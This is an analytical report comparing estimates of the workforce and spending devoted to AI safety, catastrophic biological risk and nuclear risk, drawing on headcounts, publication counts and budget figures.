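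The comparison is probably too favourable to AI safety, because people sequencing a genome agree on the finished product and can divide the work in advance, while AI safety researchers disagree about which methods would work on very capable systems. Most of the organisations on McAleese's list are also too small to run a large project alone.

### Safety against capabilities research

One reader of McAleese's post suspected that the safety field, though growing, was shrinking relative to capabilities research. He compared the 21 per cent growth in technical safety staff with some figures for AI companies and machine-learning research, and concluded that the capabilities field was growing by about 30 to 40 per cent a year.

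His evidence was that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled in size, and that the number of machine-learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. A tenfold increase over four years is 78 per cent a year, a threefold increase is 32 per cent, and doubling every two years is 41 per cent. The estimate of 30 to 40 per cent is therefore closer to the slower rates. But company headcounts include sales, legal and support staff, who have probably become a larger share as the companies gained customers.

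If technical safety grows by 21 per cent a year and capabilities research by 35 per cent, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers falls by about a tenth each year and halves in a little over six years. The result depends heavily on the safety figure. If safety grows by 26 per cent, the ratio takes about ten years to halve, and at 45 per cent, the growth in named organisations between McAleese's two counts, the ratio rises. Including governance staff would also raise the safety figure, since the whole field may have grown by as much as 40 per cent a year, but policy analysts are not substitutes for technical researchers.

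Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 (34 papers) to 6.4 per cent in 2025 (1,282 papers), according to *Whose Safety?*. Growth was fastest between 2023 and 2024, when the count rose from 160 to 580. These figures imply that, on average, the number of safety papers roughly doubled each year, while the total number of accepted papers grew by 20 to 25 per cent a year.

This comparison improves on the headcounts by applying one method to both safety and other research. But AI companies keep much of their most valuable capabilities research secret, so safety's share of published papers is probably higher than its share of all research. Researchers may also now describe some work as safety research that they would have presented differently in 2020, when the label had less prestige.

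Safety's share of published research has therefore grown, probably because of people outside the organisations that McAleese lists. The evidence on dedicated staff is much weaker, and their number is at least as likely to have fallen slightly relative to capabilities researchers as to have risen. Even in published research, the absolute gap has widened, because conferences accepted about 1,250 more safety papers in 2025 than in 2020 and about 12,000 more papers on everything else.

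## Safety researchers inside AI companies and universities

McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists about 105 FTE at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted many more, about 373 people working full-time on safety at those three companies and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short online summary of the column. That is about 3.4 per cent of the four companies' more than 11,000 staff.

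Replacing 105 with 373 would raise McAleese's total by about 270, from 1,100 to about 1,370. Growth explains little of the difference between the two counts, because they are six months apart. At 29 to 40 per cent a year, 105 people would have become about 120 in that time.

Most of the gap comes from OpenAI. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese's technical table lists 70 people at those two companies, so at most 35 of his 105 work at OpenAI. OpenAI therefore accounts for at least 165 of the 270 extra people, and whether they belong in the total depends on what they do.

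Olson described her figures as a rough estimate and referred to "safety-oriented roles". Mentat complains that she didn't define the term, which could cover jobs as different as alignment research, policy, trust and safety (dealing with abusive users and content) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

### What OpenAI's safety staff do

In May 2026, Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, also said that about 200 people work on safety at the company. He was testifying in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his estimate is the closest thing to an official figure. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), a short report from the trial, lists the groups he described. An alignment team helps train models to act in line with human values. A preparedness team handles the company's framework for dangerous capabilities, and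 a safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations. A model policy team writes the document on how models should behave, and other teams carry out investigations.

Some of these researchers would count under almost any definition of the field, and the case for including evaluators is strong. McAleese counts the model testers at METR. If he left out people doing the same tests inside OpenAI, an evaluator who moved from METR to OpenAI would no longer be counted, despite doing much the same work.

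Security is harder to classify. A thief who copied a model could run it without the developer's safeguards, and some defences against theft would also help stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. But security staff also protect customer data and trade secrets, as they do at any large company. The case for counting abuse prevention is weakest. Stopping people from getting help with a biological weapon is plainly relevant, but most abuse is fraud, harassment and the like, and one team may handle all of it.

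Fortune (2024), in an article quoting the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a much narrower count for OpenAI. It reported that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Only about 16 of them were left by August 2024. These figures are 8 to 15 per cent of Kolter's 200. If the same proportions held at all four companies, only 30 to 56 of Olson's 373 would be working on AGI safety, fewer than McAleese counted.

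| Who counts at the four companies | People | Total for the field |
|---|---|---|
| AGI safety staff only, at OpenAI's 2024 proportions | 30–56 | 1,025–1,050 |
| McAleese's estimate | 105 | 1,100 |
| Half of Olson's count | 187 | 1,180 |
| All of Olson's count | 373 | 1,370 |

The first row is probably too low, because it combines figures from different years and OpenAI may have hired more people for this work since 2024. Counting evaluators and alignment researchers but leaving out most abuse prevention and general security staff would probably give a total near the third row. In that case, McAleese missed around 80 people at these companies, and 270 is an upper limit.

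OpenAI's reorganisations make the count harder still. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes these changes. In July 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team to work on systems smarter than people, then dissolved it in May 2024. A successor called Mission Alignment began that September and lasted until February 2026, when OpenAI moved its six members into research and product teams. The company later placed its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety, to involve them earlier in decisions about models and releases.

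A count by team would have shown six people leaving the field in February, though some of them may have continued the same work. Kolter said at the trial that other teams now do some of the superalignment team's research. A count could also be too high, since people who keep a safety title may spend more of their time getting products ready.

The number of safety researchers leaving a company can overstate how many the field has lost. 苗 counts six senior safety leaders who left OpenAI within two years, the latest in July 2026, but at least four of them went to Anthropic or to non-profits working on AI safety.

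### Why 3.4 per cent says little about priorities

Olson presented her estimate as evidence of an imbalance between work on safety and work on making AI systems more powerful. But many of the 11,000 employees do neither. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the jobs AI companies were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related roles made up 31 per cent of openings at Anthropic and 28 per cent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 per cent a year earlier. Research roles of all kinds made up only 12 per cent at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI.

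Job postings show whom a company wants to hire, and its existing staff may be quite different. One listing can lead to ten hires or to none. Still, the postings suggest that total staff is the wrong comparison for safety staff. If, hypothetically, a quarter of the 11,000 employees worked on making models more capable, there would be about seven of them for each of the 373 safety staff. Among all employees, one in 29 works on safety.

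The companies' totals aren't comparable to each other either. OpenAI and Anthropic employ their salespeople directly, but Google's sales organisation sells DeepMind's models, so those salespeople aren't counted among DeepMind's staff. Denain and Hutcheson also found 27 openings at xAI for people to produce or label training data, work that the other companies tend to outsource.

The percentage of OpenAI's staff who work on safety will probably fall as the company grows. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, mostly in product development, engineering, research and sales. Two hundred safety staff would be 4.4 per cent of 4,500 employees but 2.5 per cent of 8,000. OpenAI would need about 355 to keep the share constant. If it hired 100 more safety researchers, a large addition to a field of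 this size, the share would still fall.

### Counting what companies publish

Publications offer another way to estimate how companies divide their research. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. He had Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, estimate from each title the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to yes or no, so a title with a 45 per cent chance of being about safety counted as not about safety. He used the results to fit a curve to each company's safety share over time.

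The share had risen at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind. It had clearly fallen at Anthropic, which surprised Finke, because people in AI safety generally regard Anthropic as the company that devotes the most to safety. He suggested that this reputation came mostly from 2023 and that someone judging by recent output might rank the company equal to OpenAI.

The samples are small for a conclusion like that. OpenAI's 59 posts cover 2016 to 2025, or about six a year. Even with all 59 pooled, a measured safety share of 30 per cent would have a 90 per cent interval of roughly 20 to 40 per cent. Finke noted that the intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did.

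A reader of the version posted on the forum LessWrong found a more serious problem with the Anthropic result. Finke had collected posts from the company's main research page, but Anthropic puts many alignment posts only on a separate site. The reader listed some of the missing posts, including a report on a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI. Finke replied that he would probably have to make a second version. Until someone repeats the analysis with both sites, the decline could simply reflect where Anthropic posts its work.

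Another reader doubted that any public data could answer the question, because companies publish safety research much more readily than capabilities research. Finke had expected successful capabilities results to be published after about six months, but the reader said that they rarely are. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its language models, which lowers the share of its research that counts as safety work in Finke's data.

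Selective publication can make safety look like a much larger share of a company's research than it is. Suppose a company runs 100 safety projects and 900 capabilities projects, and publishes 60 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. It would publish 60 safety papers and 45 capabilities papers, so safety would be 57 per cent of its publications but 10 per cent of its research.

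The figures in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) fit this explanation. Of 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, 255 (20 per cent) were about safety and reliability, compared with 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14 per cent). Companies may do proportionately more safety research than universities, but their share would also be higher if they kept more of their other research secret. Their safety papers mostly covered alignment, testing and evaluation, and few covered governance or problems that appear after release.

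Finke thought the biggest fault in his analysis was that it gave every publication equal weight, so a blog post announcing a minor tool counted as much as a paper that took a team a year. He suggested using preprints and weighting them by number of authors, which would better reflect effort but still leave out unpublished work.

### Safety's share of academic papers

University researchers publish most of what they do, so papers are a better guide to their work. *Whose Safety?* probably has the best measure for existential risk, because it defines safety narrowly. It used a language model to assign each of 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences to one category, based on the paper's title and abstract. The safety category covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Papers on the robustness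 of narrow systems went into a separate category. The count for 2020 to 2025 was 2,182 safety papers.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research around the world, instead uses a deliberately broad definition that covers most concepts people link to AI safety or security. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023.

| Source | Research covered | Safety's share |
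|---|---|---|
| *Whose Safety?* | Ten leading conferences, 2020–2025 | 3.1% overall, 6.4% in 2025 |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | Academic papers on generative AI, 2020 to March 2025 | 14% |
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | About 2% |

ETO uses the broadest definition of safety research but finds the smallest share, because it compares that research with a much larger body of work. If 45,000 articles are 2 per cent of the total, there are over two million articles in all, and much of this must be applied work unlike what the leading conferences publish. The 14 per cent figure is high partly because it covers only generative AI, where concern about safety is concentrated.

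ETO's definition of safety research is broad. Its top ten companies include Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, with 93 articles from 2019 to 2024, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of Bosch's work may be good safety engineering, but very little of it can be aimed at preventing human extinction.

### Safety research by country

ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024 provide the most useful comparison between countries. An article counts for a country if at least one author works at an organisation there, so one article can count for more than one country.

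| Country | Safety articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% |

China's output grew by about 36 per cent a year, and the United States' by about 11 per cent. Carnegie Mellon University produced the most articles worldwide, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. By contrast, McAleese's technical table lists only ten people in China.

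These figures probably understate Chinese research, since ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. In ETO's data for 2018 to 2023, Chinese organisations contributed to 12 per cent of all safety articles and 18 per cent of the most cited tenth, but ETO found that Chinese authors tended to be less prominent in safety than in AI research overall.

ETO's results have shifted between releases, so its ranking of countries is more reliable than the exact numbers or the size of the gaps between them. For 2018 to 2023, it attributed 30 per cent of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, to American organisations. Its figure for 2019 to 2024 is 11,829. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number in a growing field, so ETO probably changed its classifier or its underlying data.

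If Chinese researchers wrote 12 per cent of the 1,282 safety papers that *Whose Safety?* found for 2025 (about 150 papers), and each paper took half a working year, then McAleese missed roughly 75 FTE in China. Both assumptions are guesses, but it would be surprising if the true number were as low as ten.

### From papers to people

The number of authors is a poor substitute for the number of researchers, because many authors are supervisors, students on a short project, or colleagues who ran one experiment. *Whose fairness?* (2026), which examines the neighbouring field of research on bias in AI, found 1,145 different authors in the United States on 389 papers, or nearly three per paper. At that rate, the 1,282 safety papers from 2025 would have about 3,800 authors. First authors usually do most of the work, and the study found 304 of them in the United States on 337 papers. At that rate,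 the safety papers would have about 1,150 first authors.

Neither number is in FTE. Getting there requires something like

FTE = P × R × T ÷ A

where P is the number of safety papers published in a year and R is the share of them that bear on existential risk. T is the total working time that all the authors put into an average paper, in years. A is the share of the field's research time that leads to one of the papers in P, as opposed to a rejected paper, an abandoned project or something published elsewhere.

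The bibliometric studies supply P but not the other three quantities. The next table shows the result for 1,282 papers with invented values.

| | R | T (years) | A | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 140 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 640 |
| High | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2,300 |

Researchers could narrow this range with fairly little effort. They could ask a few hundred authors how long their last paper took and how much of their work was never published. Experts could judge a random sample of papers to estimate R, though they would disagree about borderline cases. T may be low, because *Whose Safety?* reports that 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated metrics, and such experiments usually take less time than studies with human participants.

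The FTE figures in the table also include company researchers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that 63 per cent of the academic and corporate safety papers it covered were academic. Applying that share gives 90 to 1,450 FTE at universities, with 400 in the middle case. A few of these researchers are already on McAleese's list.

Adding the middle university figure and 80 more company staff to McAleese's 1,100 gives nearly 1,600 full-time equivalents. Using the highest university figure and all of Olson's safety staff would bring the total to only about 2,800. 80,000 Hours' estimate of a "few thousand" people is therefore easy to reach if everyone who co-writes a safety paper counts, but reaching a few thousand full-time equivalents would require generous assumptions at nearly every step.

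## Biosecurity: a large field with few people on the worst cases

Estimates of how many people work on biological risk run from fewer than 100 to tens of thousands, while recent estimates of the size of the AI safety field differ by a factor of about three. Spending figures for biological risk run from about $38 million a year, for foundations' work on catastrophic risks, to $130 billion, for everything to do with disease outbreaks. The figures vary this much because some cover everyone who deals with outbreaks and others cover only people working on a pandemic that could end civilisation. Growth explains very little of the variation, because most of the figures date from the same few years.

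### Global and American spending

An April 2024 estimate put world spending on preventing and mitigating outbreaks at $130 billion a year. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* cites this estimate, along with figures for American biodefence spending of $17 billion in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026. That is growth of about 7 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, which 80,000 Hours considers modest after a pandemic with around seven million recorded deaths.

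80,000 Hours has published two figures for US government biosecurity spending in 2019, $17 billion and around $3 billion, and the lower one uses a narrower definition. It comes from *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, which Gregory Lewis, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Lewis started from a federal "health security" budget of $14 billion, which also covered nuclear and chemical threats, and kept only the lines for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, at about $1.6 billion each. He left out a line for general preparedness, though he thought part of it was probably relevant.

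Some official totals also cover several years. ASPR, the US agency that prepares for health emergencies, reported a projected need of $66.9 billion for vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures over fiscal years 2025 to 2029 (ASPR 2026). That is $13.4 billion a year, and funding at the level proposed for 2026 would cover about half of it. Anyone who mistook the total for an annual figure, the same kind of error as in the $130 billion estimate, would conclude that the United States needed to spend two and a half times its whole biodefence budget on countermeasures.

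### Where the $130 billion comes from

A forum writer who goes by Conrad K made the estimate during contract work for Open Philanthropy. The project took no more than 40 hours. Most of that time went into a list of foundations, and about three hours went into the calculations behind the global total.

Conrad K estimated government spending on biosecurity as a share of health spending. In American and British data, biosecurity came to about 1.5 per cent of health budgets. Conrad K lowered this to 1 per cent, because these two countries probably spend more on biosecurity than most. One per cent of the roughly $10 trillion spent on health worldwide gave $100 billion for governments. The other $30 billion or so covered companies, universities and other private sources, including about $1 billion from foundations.

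The American part of the ratio was wrong because Conrad K had read an $88.2 billion White House request as one year's budget. A reader pointed out that the money would be available over five years and that Congress might approve less. On 23 April 2024 Conrad K replaced the figure with $24.3 billion for 2023, from the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank. The correction reduced the estimated American share of all government spending on biosecurity from about 90 per cent to about 25 per cent.

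Conrad K kept the total at $130 billion, but now described the $100 billion for governments as an upper bound and thought the true figure could be half that. The total should fall, but not by the full $64 billion difference between the two American figures, because the $88.2 billion was never added into it. It affected the total only by raising the 1.5 per cent.

A rough correction is possible. Conrad K gave ratios of about 0.5 to 1.1 per cent for Britain and Australia. If the 1.5 per cent was a simple average of the American and British ratios, and the British one lay in that range, the calculation goes as follows:

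original American ratio: (2 × 1.5) − (0.5 to 1.1) = 1.9 to 2.5 per cent

corrected American ratio: (1.9 to 2.5) × 24.3 ÷ 88.2 ≈ 0.5 to 0.7 per cent

new average of the two countries: about 0.6 to 0.8 per cent

after the same one-third reduction for the rest of the world: about 0.4 to 0.54 per cent

Governments would then spend $40 billion to $54 billion a year, out of a world total of $70 billion to $85 billion. The United States would account for roughly half of government spending, which fits the reader's suspicion that 25 per cent was too low.

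The corrected total is still imprecise because the $30 billion for private spending is little more than a remainder. Conrad K was about 70 per cent confident that the figures were right to within a factor of two or three under the chosen definition of biosecurity. Allowing for other definitions widened the margin to a factor of about five.

### Fewer than 100 people, or about 160

Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In August 2025, while explaining to Wiblin why he had chosen biosecurity over AI, he said that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on "strategies that would encompass the worst-case scenarios". He didn't list them or explain how he had arrived at the number.

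In 2026 Chris Bakerlee, a member of his team, counted about 160 people whose full-time job is reducing existential risk from biology. The count comes from a list of ten projects that 80,000 Hours recommends to newcomers. Bakerlee called it rough and didn't name the people, but he explained whom he counted. He left out people whose jobs are only partly about biosecurity, and people whose work helps somewhat but isn't aimed directly at the problem. He included everyone at organisations squarely focused on existential biological risk, even those who care more about the other benefits of their projects.

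The last rule probably explains much of the difference between the two figures. Bakerlee's figure partly counts people by organisation, while Snyder-Beattie's covers only people working on particular strategies. A laboratory manager at a specialised non-profit would be on Bakerlee's list but perhaps not in Snyder-Beattie's estimate. The field probably also grew, since Snyder-Beattie was recruiting for new projects when he spoke. But at AI safety's growth rate of 29 to 40 per cent a year, a field of 100 people would reach only 130 to 140 after a year. The two figures are best treated as one rough estimate of 100 to 160 people, and can't be used to measure the field's growth.

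Comparison with 2020 is better evidence of growth. In 2020, Lewis knew of only three main centres working explicitly on global catastrophic biological risks: the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins, the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Openings were rare, and he hoped that a mature field could absorb "dozens" of suitable people. The field seems to have passed that point.

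Spending data give the narrow count some support. After correcting an error in the breakdown, Conrad K put foundation spending on areas specific to GCBRs at about $38 million a year, or 3.6 per cent of what foundations spend on biosecurity. That is about $235,000 for each of 160 people, a plausible cost for a specialist's salary and overheads, though the figures are from different years and grants also pay for equipment. However, Open Philanthropy alone supplied about $30 million a year. The headcounts and the spending figure may agree because they all describe the organisations that one funder supports, and its staff could easily overlook people with other funding.

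Of the 160, only about ten work full-time on mirror life. Mirror bacteria would consist of mirror images of the molecules found in all known organisms. Nobody has made one, but immune systems might fail to recognise them, so they could infect people, animals and plants. They could also persist in soil and dust. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates and people who had been trying to create mirror cells, warned of these dangers and argued that researchers should stop trying to make them. Most of the 38 presumably had other full-time jobs, so Bakerlee's rules would exclude them, although 80,000 Hours regards their warning as one of the biggest successes in biosecurity in recent years.

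### How much ordinary biosecurity helps

Lewis thought the existing field did a good deal to reduce the worst risks without concentrating on them. Conventional policymakers give some weight to the long-term future, and they also want to prevent a catastrophe that threatened civilisation because it would kill huge numbers of people now. Many measures also help against both small and very large threats, such as surveillance systems that can detect outbreaks and controls on weapons materials that can stop attacks.

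He compared putting more effort into the whole field to "buying the index", as an investor buys a bit of every company on the stock market. He thought people could do better by choosing the work most relevant to GCBRs, and his first choice was to redirect or supplement what governments already do. That strategy makes sense only if the existing work has considerable value against the worst cases.

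American biodefence spending of $27 billion is about 700 times the $38 million that foundations spend on GCBRs, so it would contribute as much against the worst cases even if each dollar were only one seven-hundredth as effective. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* proposes $3.3 billion, $355 million less than the agency received for 2026. The proposed cut is more than nine times the foundations' annual spending on GCBRs.

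Lewis estimated quality-adjusted spending on GCBRs, which discounts work that does little to reduce them, at about $1 billion a year. According to 80,000 Hours, most of this comes from work with other aims. If specialised work accounts for about $38 million, ordinary biosecurity accounts for over 95 per cent of the total. Lewis called the adjustment a guess, and it depends on the budget he started with. His $1 billion is a third of the $3 billion he counted for the United States, but less than 4 per cent of the current $27 billion. Applying the one-third share to the larger budget would give $9 billion, but most of the increase would come from a wider definition of biodefence.

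How much the ordinary work helps depends on the measure and the pathogen. Conrad K's breakdown shows where foundations put their money.

| Type of work | Foundation spending per year | Use against the worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | $309 million | Useful against known pathogens and close relatives, but someone could design a pathogen to evade existing vaccines |
| Disease surveillance | $205 million | Useful if people fall ill quickly, but systems that look for symptoms would miss a pathogen that spreads silently |
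| Protective equipment | $4 million | Useful against almost anything people could breathe in |

These amounts are crude because Conrad K divided each foundation's spending equally among its stated interests. The same method gave $114 million for antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive drugs, while another source estimated $200 million to $230 million. An error of that size could not account for the difference between spending on vaccines and spending on protective equipment.

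Bakerlee considers medical countermeasures a secondary priority, partly because vaccines take time to develop and distribute. Research on vaccines that work against many pathogens, or that manufacturers can adapt quickly, would help more. Metagenomic sequencing can improve surveillance because it reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, and so can find a pathogen before anyone has symptoms. Conrad K could not separate surveillance for GCBRs from other surveillance because researchers use much the same technology for both.

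Of the measures used against ordinary outbreaks, protective equipment carries over best to extreme pandemics. 80,000 Hours recommends reusable rubber respirators, which typically filter out 99 per cent of particles, cost less than $50 and last more than ten years in storage. The non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity estimated that supplying them to the world's essential workers would cost about $50 billion over 20 years, or $2.5 billion a year, which is less than a tenth of the American biodefence budget. The field already has enough money to pay for this measure, which would work in an extreme pandemic, but hasn't chosen to do so.

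Antimicrobial resistance is harder to classify. Lewis doesn't count it as a GCBR, because even a pessimistic model projects 100 million deaths over 35 years, well short of his rough threshold of 10 per cent of humanity. Conrad K replied, in effect, that an attacker would want a drug-resistant pathogen, and that detecting resistance takes essentially the same techniques as detecting a new disease. They can both be right, because some research on resistance would help against a threat to civilisation even though resistance isn't one itself.

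There are two good reasons to give ordinary biosecurity work much less weight when estimating how many people work on the worst cases. Bakerlee thinks public health specialists tend to treat engineered pathogens as outside their job, while biodefence specialists concentrate on agents from past weapons programmes and are reluctant to consider effects far beyond a battlefield. Lewis cites the billions spent on developing and stockpiling anthrax vaccines as an example of poor allocation. Anthrax is a dangerous weapon, but it doesn't normally spread from person to person, so an attack would be very unlikely to cause a pandemic.

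Some research may add to the danger. The US National Institutes of Health funded experiments that made a bird flu virus transmissible between mammals, then put a moratorium on such work. Lewis also warns against publicly exploring which genetic changes would make a pathogen most dangerous. A spending total includes such projects as positive contributions.

Mirror bacteria are the clearest case where the narrow count is the better measure, because ordinary vaccine programmes would offer little protection. According to Snyder-Beattie, all American antibiotic production would cover only about a tenth of the country's population, and people with comparable immune deficiencies tend to die even with antibiotics. Respirators and food stocks would still help. For an engineered flu virus, counting only 160 people would leave out most of the researchers and officials who would detect it and respond.

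### Organisations missing from the narrow count

Public maps of the field show how much the narrow count leaves out. In *Announcing*, Pham, Swan, Andréoletti and colleagues introduced a database of about 120 biosecurity organisations, with a filter for those focused on GCBRs. Researchers review each entry, and the database's host, biosecurity.world, records inclusion decisions so that readers can dispute them. Bakerlee's 160 people would average 1.3 per organisation, so most of the 120 must employ none of them. If the organisations had ten biosecurity staff each, an invented average, they would employ 1,200 people. The worldwide number would be higher, because the database is heavily biased towards the United States and, to a lesser extent, Britain and the rest of Europe.

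The line between specialised and general organisations isn't clear even to people who know the field. *Map of the biosecurity landscape* (Görlitz, Grimm and colleagues, 2023) lists seven think tanks in its European section as explicitly focused on catastrophic or existential risks and two as working on pandemics or biological weapons more generally. Its US section has a broader heading, "explicitly focused on biosecurity", with 16 entries, including RAND, a large policy research organisation that works on many other subjects.

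*GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025) covered 16 organisations it described as working to reduce GCBRs. One was CEPI, an international partnership that funds vaccines against epidemics. Conrad K estimates that CEPI spends about $180 million a year, nearly five times what foundations give to GCBR-specific work. Counting CEPI's staff would make the field considerably larger, but Bakerlee would probably exclude most of them because their work isn't aimed directly at existential risk.

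Universities and companies are a bigger omission. Görlitz and colleagues said that these do most of the relevant technical work, and advised newcomers on the technical side to consider ordinary research careers. But their map names only one academic laboratory, that of Nicole Wheeler at Birmingham, who develops software for recognising dangerous DNA. Keyword searches don't fill the gap, because terms such as "biosecurity" and "biorisk" turned up mostly policy articles when BlueDot Impact's *Database of potential technical biosecurity PhD advisors* was compiled. The database instead relied on recommendations, citations and searches of particular specialities to find laboratory researchers.

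Most people in the broad field work for governments. The insurance magazine Leader's Edge (2025) reported that the main federal organisations involved in American biodefence employed tens of thousands of people in 2024, before the Trump administration began making cuts. This count is very loose because it includes whole organisations, such as the National Science Foundation, which funds research in many fields unrelated to disease. *CE*, a post about how the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship chooses projects, mentions in passing that thousands of people in the non-profit sector work on health security, but gives no source.

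Important parts of biosecurity can be short of staff and money even though the federal workforce is large. When Lewis wrote, the office supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had about three full-time staff and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant.

Bakerlee's narrow count also leaves out people who took government jobs because they were worried about GCBRs, even someone who spends half their time on extreme risks at a health agency. Lewis recommended this route when specialised jobs were scarce, and 80,000 Hours still suggests that newcomers may find it easier to start in mainstream biosecurity.

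Nobody has published an estimate in full-time equivalents that counts ordinary work at partial weight, but Lewis's $1 billion can be used to make a very rough one. If half of it paid for staff at $250,000 each (both the half and the $250,000 are invented figures), it would support 2,000 full-time equivalents. That would be more than 12 times Bakerlee's count, but a small fraction of the people who work on infectious disease.

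## Nuclear risk: large government budgets and a shrinking independent field

Governments pay for nearly all the work on nuclear risk, and many of the agencies that do it also build or maintain the weapons. In its problem profile *Nuclear weapons*, which uses figures from around 2024, 80,000 Hours estimates that governments spend about $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk. It reduces this to about $1 billion after adjusting for quality, and puts philanthropic spending at around $30 million. Neither government figure is easy to convert into a headcount, because specialists disagree about which government employees make nuclear war less likely.

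### From $10 billion to $1 billion

80,000 Hours lists several of the budgets it had in mind, though it doesn't add them up.

| Programme or body | Approximate annual budget |
|---|---|
| US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), weapons modernisation | $19.8 billion |
| NNSA, non-proliferation, emergency response and counter-terrorism | $2.5 billion |
| US Defense Threat Reduction Agency | $1 billion |
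| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), safety, security and verification | €200 million |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) | $125 million |
| UN Office for Disarmament Affairs | $10 million |
| US State Department's arms control bureau | $8 million |

Excluding weapons modernisation, these come to just under $4 billion. The other $6 billion would have to come from countries such as Russia and China, whose finances are opaque, or from work on the weapons themselves that also makes them safer.

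The total is marked down because most of the money goes to counter-terrorism and non-proliferation (stopping more states or groups from getting nuclear weapons). The existing nuclear powers can all agree on those aims, but they spend much less on preventing a war among themselves. An earlier version of the profile added that some of the spending protects only one country or gives it an advantage over another. That version reduced a total of $10 billion or more to between $1 billion and $10 billion, and the current figure is at the bottom of that range.

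Founders Pledge, a charity that encourages entrepreneurs to give away part of their wealth, gave an example of why the type of nuclear attack matters. If a terrorist bomb would kill 100,000 people and an all-out war a billion, preventing the war is worth 10,000 times as much, all else being equal. By that ratio, money spent on preventing nuclear terrorism would count for almost nothing, but terrorism could be more likely or easier to prevent. Non-proliferation also affects the chance of war between states, because each new nuclear power creates more pairs of countries that could fight a nuclear war.

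Even the $10 billion figure is arguably misleading, because it probably includes reactor safety, the protection of nuclear material and parts of the weapons programme. Counting only the offices that deal with arms control and threat reduction would give a much lower total. But the other programmes also bear on nuclear war, since stolen material can become a bomb and a faulty weapon can cause an accident. The total therefore depends on how much weight each programme is given.

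80,000 Hours doesn't derive its own weights. It says it is extremely uncertain, but that $1 billion sounds reasonable and is roughly similar to its guess for pandemic prevention. That the two adjusted totals are similar is therefore weak evidence that governments make a similar effort on both problems.

### Weapons staff and war planners

The $19.8 billion for weapons modernisation is the hardest item to classify, because 80,000 Hours considers its effect on the risk unclear. If each dollar of it did a twentieth as much good as a dollar aimed directly at preventing nuclear war, it would add about $1 billion to the adjusted total, doubling it. If it did harm at the same rate, it would cancel out the total.

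Specialists sometimes disagree about how a particular weapon affects nuclear risk. In 2023 the United States decided not to develop a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile. 80,000 Hours thought this might be a success, because an enemy couldn't tell whether such a missile was carrying a nuclear warhead. An expert then pointed out that American bombers already pose this problem to a greater degree. Others have argued that the missile would discourage attacks with small nuclear weapons, since the United States could respond in kind without escalating. 80,000 Hours still guesses that the missile is destabilising, but isn't sure. Whether the engineers who would have built it belong in a count of people reducing nuclear risk depends on whether the missile would have reduced that risk.

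War planners can also reduce the risk. In 1981 two Pentagon officials, Franklin Miller and Gil Klinger, found that American war plans called for destroying as many targets as quickly as possible, although the official guidance recommended some restraint, and they rewrote the top-level guidance. Seven years later, Miller reviewed the targets again and concluded that the United States could halve the number of strategic weapons it said it needed. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons safety and security*, a career guide, says this work probably played a substantial part in the deep cuts of the 1990s. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Miller argued for raising the American force to between 3,000 and 3,500 weapons. A headcount based on his job title would leave out his contribution to the cuts, and people who think larger arsenals are dangerous would probably not want to count his later work.

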